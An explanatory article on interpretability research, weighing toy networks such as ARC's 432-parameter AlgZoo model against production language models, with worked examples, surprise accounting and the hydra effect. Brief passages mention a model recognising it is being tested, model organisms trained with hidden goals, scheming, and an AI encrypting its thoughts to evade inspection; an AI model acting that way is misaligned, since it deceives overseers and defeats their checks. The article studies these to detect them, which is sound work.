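# Toy models and production models as objects of interpretability research

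## What toy models and production models are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It is needed because developers do not specify what a network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Developers choose the architecture and training procedure, and training then sets the numerical parameters. Researchers disagree about which networks to study. Some study toy models, which are networks whose architecture, training data or both are deliberately kept simple so that researchers can analyze them closely. Others study production models, the language models that companies build for real use.

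Interpretability researchers study models ranging from tiny networks to commercial language models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One network near the small end has 432 parameters. It takes in ten numbers and returns the position of the second-largest, with 95.3% accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released it in January 2026 as part of a collection called *AlgZoo*. ARC presented the collection as a challenge to the field because its own researchers had put substantial effort into this network and failed to understand it fully. Nobody has come close to fully explaining a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 either. But Anthropic's researchers found a direction in that model's internal activity associated with recognising that it is being tested, and by subtracting it they partly repaired a safety evaluation that had stopped giving usable results. *A Pragmatic Vision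 for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, presents this work as an example to follow.

ARC concludes that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions. The DeepMind team thinks toy models are so different from the most capable systems that a project can easily end up studying the toy models' quirks. Much of the dispute comes from the groups' somewhat different goals, since ARC wants complete explanations and the DeepMind team wants useful ones.

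### The parts of a transformer

Almost all language models in current use are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Ralph" with a space before it may be a single token, while "Ralph" without one may become "R" and "alph". It then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the embedding. From there on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer of the model contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these takes the stream as its input and adds its output back in. In a model of two layers the final vector at a position is therefore a plain sum,

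h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

where e is the embedding and a and m are the outputs of the attention layers and the MLPs. (This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most real models apply along the way.) A last matrix converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The sum also lets a researcher take the final vector apart, one component at a time.

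An attention layer consists of several attention heads operating in parallel, which are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns proportions to the positions up to that point, uses them to average the information it extracts from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. One pair of matrices determines the proportions, and another pair determines what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues found that, because of this split, a head in a single-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

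An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector that goes back into the stream. The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each input.

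A person can follow a very small transformer's computation by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Its main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, twelve of which hold the input. The whole computation takes two steps. First, an MLP writes a 1 into one of the two remaining dimensions wherever the token is x, and a 0 elsewhere. Then an attention head attends equally to all positions so far, averages those values, and writes the result into the last dimension. By contrast, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers, and a large model's residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

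### Features, circuits and ablation

In the compiled network, each of the two working dimensions stands for one thing. Trained language models are rarely so tidy, and a single neuron in them often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as directions in its activation space. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the concept and that changing the activation change the behaviour associated with the concept. A feature that meets both requirements may still be only one of several representations of the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers language models towards or away from refusing a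 request, but this does not show that refusal depends on that direction alone.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable part of a model's computation. A common example is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers have traced the attention heads that produce this answer in several models. Some circuit studies look for the components behind a capability across a set of such sentences, while others trace how features lead to one output on a single input.

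Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means removing or overwriting its activity and seeing how the output changes. Ablation gives causal evidence, which is stronger than correlation, but it can mislead. Other components sometimes compensate for the ablated one (the "hydra effect"), which makes a component that normally matters look unnecessary.

### From compiled programs to commercial models

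The word "toy" can refer to a simplified network or to simplified data. Ziming Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, points out that a physicist's toy model has to explain data from nature, whereas an AI researcher can design both the data and the network. Liu classes each as simple or complex and counts every combination as a toy model except a complex network trained on complex data. By this definition, a full-sized language-model architecture trained on an artificial, controlled task is a toy model, and so is a tiny network trained on ordinary text. The table lists the usual objects of study in rough order of realism.

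| Object | Example | Network | Data | What researchers know at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-compiled network | The letter-counting transformer of Lindner and colleagues | Simple | None (no training) | The entire mechanism |
| Network on synthetic data | A small network that compresses invented features | Simple | Simple | Which features the data contain |
| Network on an algorithmic task | ARC's 432-parameter network | Simple | Simple | The exact rule and every correct answer |
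| Toy language model | A transformer of one to four layers | Simple | Complex | The architecture and weights |
| Small text model | GPT-2 small, with 12 layers | Fairly complex | Complex | The architecture and weights |
| Open-weight model | Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 | Complex | Complex | The architecture and weights |
| Closed frontier model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 | Complex | Complex | For outsiders, little beyond inputs and outputs |

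Researchers lose most of their independent knowledge of what a network computes in the first steps from compiled networks toward production models. With a compiled network, a researcher can check an explanation against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the network computes. But compiled networks are less realistic. The compiler of Lindner and colleagues reserves separate dimensions for every variable in the program, which makes the networks sparse and inefficient, and they claim only that training could in principle arrive at such weights. They also describe a way of compressing the networks into fewer dimensions, partly to make them more realistic. With a network trained on an algorithmic task, the researcher still knows the right answers but not how the network gets them, because a task such as finding the second-largest of ten numbers can be done in many ways. For language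 models, even toy ones, researchers also lack an exact rule for the right answers, because nobody can write down the correct procedure for predicting the next word of ordinary text.

The ordering is rough, and people disagree about which models count as toys. GPT-2 small has the full transformer architecture and learned from web text, so it is hard to call it a toy under Liu's definition. But the DeepMind team group it with toy models as too artificial and too far from the frontier. They say the same of constructed model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to have a specified behaviour so they can study it. A model organism can be very large but still artificial because of how it acquired the behaviour, so it is hard to place on a single scale of realism.

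### What researchers use toy models for

Much of the argument about toy models runs together three uses that call for different standards of success.

A toy model can be a source of hypotheses about larger models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, hoping to find simple algorithmic patterns that would also apply to larger models. Their best-known result was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Such a hypothesis succeeds if the pattern appears where the toy model would lead researchers to expect it, even if their analysis of the toy model is incomplete. A flawless analysis is of little use for this purpose if nothing similar appears in other models.

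Toy models also serve as a test bed for methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wanted to detect whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing it. They began with a task that has known solutions, deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and generated 100 networks for each. Their score was high for networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A method that failed this test should not be trusted on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence, since the known answers may be easier to recover than unknown ones, so a good test bed has to present the same difficulties as real models.

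Finally, researchers can try to explain a toy model completely for its own sake, without reference to any larger network. They define "complete" in different ways. Elhage and colleagues thought they understood their one-layer models in the way one understands a giant linear regression. They saw no algorithmic mystery left, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, far more than anyone can hold in mind. ARC uses a numerical standard, under which an explanation is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its structure, without running it on examples. Understanding is full when the total surprise in bits, including any surprising checks within the deduction itself, is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC also has an easier test, matching the precision of random sampling with the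 same amount of computing.

### What it takes for a result to transfer

A finding transfers when researchers first obtain it in a toy model and it then recurs in a production model. Liu reports a common criticism of toy models, that what works in one may not work in a real model, and if it does, it may work for entirely different reasons. Because of this second possibility, a superficial match is not enough to show transfer. Anyone claiming transfer has to establish whether the representation and the computation are the same in both models, and whether the shared mechanism accounts for most of the behaviour.

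Two models can contain the same information without using it in the same way. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can establish that information about, say, sentence length is present in both models, but not that either model uses it. The components involved are also a poor guide to whether two models use the same algorithm. Earlier work that Sun and Toneva build on found that larger models in the Pythia family, a series of open models in different sizes, need more components for indirect object identification than smaller ones do, although the underlying algorithm stays the same.

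Sun and Toneva applied their score to this task. They alter components of a model that lie outside its circuit, which yields variants that should share its algorithm, and then check whether the model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of a second model. The score is 0 if they always are, and 1 if they are only half the time, as expected by chance. Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters matched one another closely, with an average score of 0.73, as did the GPT-2 models, with an average of 0.92. The average between the two families was 0.13, though two of the pairings scored higher for reasons that remain unclear. On this task, family was a better guide to the algorithm than size. This supports studying a large model through a smaller one from the same family, but is evidence against using just any small model. However, this is only one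 task, and the procedure requires knowing the circuit in both models beforehand, so researchers still have to find the circuit in the large model.

The easiest question to overlook is how much a mechanism explains. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Researchers usually count a circuit for a capability as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a dataset they chose to exercise that capability. A circuit that accounts for nearly all of a model's success on sentences about John and Mary may account for very little of how it handles pronouns in a novel. Similarly, a large model could contain induction heads that represent and compute exactly what their counterparts in a two-layer model do, while most of its ability to learn from a prompt comes from other mechanisms.

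## The case for understanding small models first

Most explanations of large models cover only part of what those models do. Some researchers think the remedy is to go back to networks small enough to explain completely. ARC argues that "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, which aims at full explanations, has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models relative to partly understanding incredibly complex ones. Researchers had already tried to fully explain some networks, such as ones that check whether parentheses balance or do modular addition. But ARC thinks the field is still nowhere near fully explaining its own small networks. ARC blames the neglect partly on confusion about what an explanation is.

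Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, made the same case in a talk in August 2026. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) asks what it would mean to completely understand a frontier model's internal computation, and approaches the question through models with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives a different argument for working upwards. Gao wants full understanding for two reasons. First, it can settle questions that a model's behavior cannot, such as whether the model is scheming. Gao compares this to using a proper debugger after a long time spent adding print statements and guessing. Second, future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety technique works are more likely to know when it will stop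 working.

Gao argues that researchers can learn how to understand larger models by starting with small ones. An interpretable GPT-1 (OpenAI's 2018 language model), for example, would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. They might find patterns that recur inside models and use them to make their methods more efficient. A technique that could never run on a frontier model might therefore still be a necessary step. Gao's example is the weight-sparse transformer, which OpenAI trains from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao admits that nobody has a fully rigorous definition of full understanding, but thinks this matters little for now, because every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

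Gao's argument depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next size up. ARC's argument could hold even if they don't, because it needs only the weaker premise that a field unable to explain a tiny network completely is also unable to explain a huge one completely.

### Peas, mice and brains

The history of biology gives some support for starting with small models. Gregor Mendel found regularities of inheritance in peas because he could isolate traits, cross plants and count the results. *The pea the mouse and the LLM* applies this lesson to machine learning, and also draws on the work of the cancer researcher Judah Folkman, whose mice made controlled intervention possible. The essay's candidates for similar test subjects in machine learning include Boolean formulas, modular arithmetic and small transformers. It also acknowledges that many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

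Neuroscientists have a similar debate. *Not playing around*, a December 2025 essay in The Transmitter, argues that models with just a few neurons remain essential and may be all that neuroscience needs. There is some evidence that simplified models can match a brain closely. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) add simple biological details, such as a limited energy budget and non-negative firing rates, to artificial networks that have to solve a task. They argue that such models predict brain responses down to the tuning of single neurons. They also argue that surprisingly few details matter, but that a model without those few would learn a different algorithm.

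The analogy between Mendel's peas and toy networks is weaker than it looks. Mendel's findings apply to people because peas and people inherited the same machinery from common ancestors. A recurrent network with 16 neurons and a transformer with billions of parameters share a training method rather than an ancestor, and researchers dispute whether that produces similar mechanisms. *Milking a spherical cow* (Beer, Barwich and Severino, 2024) observes that neuroscientists have tended to favor models that are grounded in data and make specific, testable predictions. ARC's networks do not model any larger system, so there are no recordings to check them against. Biologists use mice largely because they cannot do the same experiments on people, whereas a researcher with a language model's weights can ablate any part of it as often as they like. Peas show that a simple system can reveal a general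 law, but that is no reason to expect one from a particular toy network.

### The networks in AlgZoo

AlgZoo contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in four families, one for each algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the longest on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and keep a set of running values, the hidden state. At each step the network computes

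hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ),

where xₜ is the current number, hₜ is the hidden state so far (starting at zero), A and b are weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. After the last of n numbers, a further matrix C turns the final hidden state into one score per position, s = C hₙ, and the highest score is the network's answer. With d neurons in the hidden state there are d² weights in A, d in b and nd in C. For 16 neurons and ten numbers, that makes 256 + 16 + 160 = 432.

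ARC built the smallest interesting case by hand. It has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. The weights are

b = (1, −1), A = [−1, 1; 1, −1], C = [1, −1; −1, 1],

with a semicolon between the rows of a matrix. Suppose the input is (3, 1). The first number gives ReLU(3, −3), so the hidden state is (3, 0). At the second step A turns (3, 0) into (−3, 3), and adding b times 1 gives (−2, 2), which ReLU turns into (0, 2). Then C produces the scores (−2, 2). The higher score belongs to position 1, counting from 0, and the number there is indeed the smaller one.

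The network works for every other pair of unequal numbers too. After the first step, one neuron holds x₀ if x₀ is positive, and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative. At the second step, the two neurons receive x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and C recovers both by subtraction, so position 0 scores x₁ − x₀ and position 1 scores x₀ − x₁. The smaller number therefore gets the higher score. A reader can be certain that the network is 100% accurate on such pairs without testing it, even on (3, 1).

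### Mechanistic estimates and surprise

Trained networks are messier, and arguments about them are seldom exact. ARC's standard allows for this by requiring only an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its structure, which ARC calls a "mechanistic estimate". Such an estimate can be very bad. For example, before any analysis, one could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. So ARC grades its estimates in two ways.

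The simpler method is to measure an estimate's error against the compute used, with random sampling as the baseline. Sampling improves slowly with more inputs: ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic procedure always does at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network. Hilton presented the principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability in the October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*. Because one estimate can be right by luck, ARC proposes adding noise to the network's weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

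Surprise accounting is stricter. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines it by a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the things that happened to work out in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the result still looks afterwards. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. There are 256 possible inputs, and the circuit outputs TRUE for every one. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all land heads, or 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit to the first term, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. But the bottom half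 of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the output has to be TRUE. Checking that all the gates fit this pattern brings the first term to 23 bits and the second to zero.

That explanation is a proof, but ARC does not require proofs in general. A proof about a neural network has to allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts, even when they interact only incidentally, and in a large network these allowances add up until the guarantee is useless. ARC instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation, much as people expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros although nobody has proved it. For one small transformer, the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the provable lower bounds were. However, such an estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone finds more structure.

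### Three trained networks

ARC has published its analysis of three trained networks from the second-largest family. Each analysis also led to an improved version built by hand.

| Neurons | Numbers read | Parameters | Trained accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
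| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Incomplete |

In the 10-parameter network, the difference between the two scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the pair of inputs falls in. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ need to be equal, and training has made them equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. This small mismatch makes the network wrong on about 1 in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate. ARC calculated the 1 in 13,000 figure with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

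The surprise totals about 40 bits, with 14 from the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from the comparisons in the four easy regions, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much selection to find the network, so it is fairly comfortable saying it fully understands the network.

Checking each region is infeasible for bigger networks, though, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise of such an explanation would soon exceed all the information in the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

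In the 432-parameter network, ARC instead looked for features in the hidden state and found some. Suppose the network has read 4, 7 and 2. Neuron 2 then holds roughly 7, the largest number before the latest one. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded that, here 0. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest, 7 − 2 = 5. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, here the 7, so it holds 4 − 2 = 2. Neuron 1 instead ignores the number two places before the latest. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99% of the time.

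The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC's account covers five of them. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that do not separate into neat groups. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its hand-built network. Its descriptions of the five are also approximate, and it has not worked out how the approximation errors build up as the features get more complicated. ARC knows a good deal about this network but still cannot deduce from that knowledge that the accuracy should be 95.3%. It thinks that even matching random sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough.

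### Attempts since January 2026

Some readers of ARC's announcement tried to explain the 432-parameter network in the comments. One found that a simple formula closely predicts the activity of four neurons (R² = 0.992) from the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. But the reader could explain only part of how the weights produce this pattern and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

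Keane, another reader, sorted the neurons by behavior into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases. Keane found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, which suggests that interference from the smaller numbers causes its errors. Ablating almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. Someone replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, and asked for the analysis as a mechanistic estimate, with the correlations deduced from the weights. Keane then split the computation into a separate linear map for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, but was unsure that this met the request. In a talk at the end of August, Hilton still described networks of this kind as "uninterpreted".

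ARC acknowledged in June 2026 that estimation from the weights is difficult for trained networks "even for tiny models". It is betting that it can first solve the problem for networks with random weights and then adapt the solution to each step of training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues do this for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Without running the network on any input, they calculate how the known input distribution changes from layer to layer, tracking its means, its covariances and some higher-order statistics that measure how far it departs from a bell curve.

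On networks 256 neurons wide, ARC's best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. The results were especially good for rare events. For an output that occurs about once in 570,000 inputs, the method was typically within 30% of the true probability, using only as much compute as 5,695 samples. That few samples would usually miss the event altogether. This matters to ARC because the failures it worries about most may be rare.

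Depth remains a problem for these methods. *Predicting a network without running* (jamesrahenry, August 2026) is a contestant's account of the first phase of a public contest that ARC set up to improve them. The contest used random networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and purely analytic entries lost to carefully designed sampling. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formulas would have placed about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own measurements, sampling overtakes the formulas at about 24 layers when the network is 64 wide, and somewhere beyond 48 layers when it is 1,024 wide. The second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. If the measurements are right, that shape should suit analytic methods much better.

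None of this explains the 432-parameter network, because a random network lacks the learned structure that ARC could not account for. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and think that finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training process. They leave that to future work, along with inputs from the real world rather than a formula.

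### What the failure shows

ARC argues that since language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, fully understanding AlgZoo's networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is hard to dispute as a claim about complete explanations, because it would be odd if a method could fully explain a model with billions of parameters but not one with 432.

Work on small networks will not necessarily lead to large ones. An explanation of one small network may not even fit another trained on the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks that learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of neurons that sufficed to carry the answer, by a fixed threshold, had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.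 The method of explaining therefore has to carry over, rather than any single explanation. ARC seems to accept this, since it says a good method should also work on five further networks of the same architecture and will have to be mostly algorithmic.

A tiny network may also be harder to understand than its size suggests. ARC's hand-built network needed 22 neurons for a task that a trained network did with 16, though the trained one was somewhat less accurate. Keane found that the trained network could spare almost none of its neurons. A larger network with spare neurons might do the same task in a way that is easier to understand. If so, parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, and going from a few hundred parameters to a few billion could be easier in some respects than ARC's argument implies.

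The more radical response is that full understanding was the wrong goal. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that if the goal is for a person to understand an AI system well enough to answer any question about it, it is unattainable, because AI systems inherit much of the world's detail and no human mind can hold that much. Requiring the person to answer only one question, whichever it is, with plenty of time would not solve the problem. To be sure of the answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the system invalidates it, which again requires all the detail. Gao's side could instead ask only for good heuristic arguments. The commenter used to be more hopeful about those, but thinks that phenomena such as self-repair make them hard in practice, and wondered why anyone would still call such a modest aim ambitious. Even so, the commenter wanted most of this research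 to continue as part of a wider portfolio.

The other comments give reasons to make the bet, but none of them makes the goal look more attainable. One person thought a research agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Another pointed out that less ambitious methods may fail completely against an AI that encrypts its thoughts. A third proposed fully understanding one-layer models, then two-layer, then four-layer ones.

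ARC has a better answer to the first half of the objection, because it does not need a person to understand the explanation. It wants an algorithm to find the explanation and use it to compute an estimate, and it remarks that this approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". To address the worry about hidden structure, ARC would search thoroughly and assume there is none where the search finds none. This works only if the search is good enough, and so far no search has been good enough for 432 parameters. ARC's choice of targets also leaves room for partial success, since a method that estimates rare failures better than sampling would be useful even if nobody fully understood the network.

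In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's returning executive director describes its agenda as two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the computation was. The director thinks the first is very likely true, gives the second less than even odds, and estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a significant probability that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

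## The case for studying production models directly

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for the complete explanations that ARC and Gao still want, partly because ambitious work had made disappointing progress and partly because more capable models had made it possible to study new questions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers choose a "North Star", meaning a stepping stone towards making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and then a "proxy task" that they can attempt on today's models to measure their progress towards it. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behavior in a current model.

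The team also allows for curiosity-driven research, as long as it starts in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways and looks worth studying from several points of view. Its examples include how reasoning models compute their answers, deception in deployed models, and whether models have goals or beliefs. The team excludes toy models, GPT-2 small and constructed model organisms because it worries about studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that projects on such models can be great, but holds them to a higher standard, requiring a convincing North Star and proxy task.

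The exclusion does not cover all work on model organisms. The team praises an exercise in which researchers trained a model organism to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The difference seems to be that the exercise had a fixed question with a known answer, whereas someone exploring an artificial model freely cannot easily tell a discovery about language models from a side effect of how the model was made.

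In an earlier interview, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described people who write detailed research proposals about toy models without including a step for checking the language models they care about. He had some sympathy with them, since real models are "messy and ugly and cursed", but he thought it a crucial mistake to ignore the models that researchers ultimately want to understand. Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, similarly urges researchers to analyze problems that matter, rather than only toy problems that illustrate a method they hope someone else will find a use for.

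One commenter on the team's announcement objected that requiring a route to impact might have ruled out Newton and Darwin, who could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that this might be true and wants part of the field to do curiosity-driven science. But it thinks researchers find this work so appealing that there is already too much of it relative to its value. This claim is about what an additional researcher should do, so it is compatible with some people continuing to study toy models.

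### Casper's two challenges

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made a harsher criticism in 2023. He thought that much of the field did "streetlight interpretability", working on models and tasks chosen because the available methods could handle them. So he trained two networks on secret rules and challenged others to recover the rules from the networks. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes the results.

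The first network classified images of handwritten digits. Its rule labeled an image 1 if it was very close to or very far from one particular image, and 0 if it was in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for that image and "anti-detectors" for its opposite, and output 1 when either kind responded. Casper called this a clear win because he had not selected the network for being easy to interpret.

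The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers (x, y) into two categories by a deliberately odd rule. One step added 3 to a running total if x² was less than 200√y, another used a remainder after division by 8, and the label depended on whether the total ended up negative. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how this network worked too, but they did not recover the rule, and they argued that recovering it from the network was infeasible. They showed that the embeddings did almost all of the computation and the attention layer very little. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs.

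Casper took this as a counterexample to the hope that networks learn neat programs. He worried that hand-picked tasks had encouraged that hope, and he expected very limited progress in thoroughly explaining models that are not toys.

The second challenge supports Casper's complaint about hand-picking. When someone else chose the task, even a one-layer transformer had no neat algorithm to find, so the neat algorithms in published work may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to publish on. The challenge is much weaker evidence about production models, because it requires generalizing from a toy network to a large one, which Casper himself distrusts. A rule full of arbitrary thresholds also gives a network little to learn except where the thresholds fall, while some of what a language model has to learn, such as copying a name from earlier in a text, has a short general solution. Casper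 also cites theoretical work and the practical difficulty of interpreting real models.

A reader defended toy problems in a comment replying to Casper. The reader argued that more people can work on them, that they are easier to iterate on, and that they isolate one part of a difficulty so that researchers need not solve several at once. The reader also considered them especially good for trying out immature ideas that do not yet work well enough to justify a large investment, and said researchers can discard the solutions that do not scale. Casper answered that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and a lack of scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive. Researchers can learn which solutions to discard only if someone tries them on larger models, and Nanda complained that people leave out that step.

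### How a clean setting can mislead

Toy models are arguably bound to look neater than production models. A network that learns only to add numbers modulo 113, for example, has 113² = 12,769 possible sums to learn, and the same operation solves all of them. No other task uses the network's neurons, so a single circuit can dominate the network.

Long training can then simplify the network further. Researchers often train such networks for far longer than it takes to fit the examples, and use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training examples push it back up. A network might memorize some sums and also learn a general method for adding. If the general method gets the same answers with smaller weights, weight decay favors it, and the memorized answers gradually fade. A researcher who examines the network after training then sees one circuit and few traces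 of how it developed.

Developers usually apply weight decay to language models too, but the task and training are otherwise very different. The same weights have to predict computer code, recipes and legal contracts. An attention head that copies a name in one sentence may do an unrelated job in a table of figures. Several partial solutions to one problem can persist because each improves some predictions a little, and because developers do not train on the same small set of examples thousands of times until only the best solution remains. A toy model's circuit may therefore be neat because of its task and training schedule, and a researcher who expects equally neat circuits in a language model would be disappointed.

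The DeepMind team thinks language models contain some legible structure, which drives the most important aspects of their behavior, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. In the team's view, interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure and has made little progress on the heuristics. A toy model with only the legible structure would give researchers no practice at interpreting the heuristics.

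The first step of the argument is doubtful, though, because ARC's 432-parameter network has a task as clean as addition, yet most of its neurons do not fall into neat groups. A clean task therefore does not guarantee a clean mechanism, and toy models can offer some practice with messy mechanisms. The argument also shows only that neatness could come from the setting. Researchers' unexpected findings in trained language models can help show whether small, simple models have actually misled anyone.

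### Self-repair

Because the residual stream is a sum, each component adds something directly to the score of each possible next token. Researchers call this contribution the component's direct effect. Ablating the component removes that contribution and may also deprive later components of information they need, so it seems that the total loss should be at least as large as the direct effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating a layer often lowered the score of a model's answer by less than the layer had contributed to it, because later layers partly made up for the loss. They studied a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt,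 then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed much more than before. Late MLPs, which normally push down the score of the leading answer, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost score.

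When a layer is removed, later attention layers and MLPs compensate in different ways. A later attention layer that raises its contribution appears to take over the missing layer's function, while the MLPs only stop cancelling part of the missing layer's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later MLP then subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The head then looks less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests, even though no other component has taken over its function.

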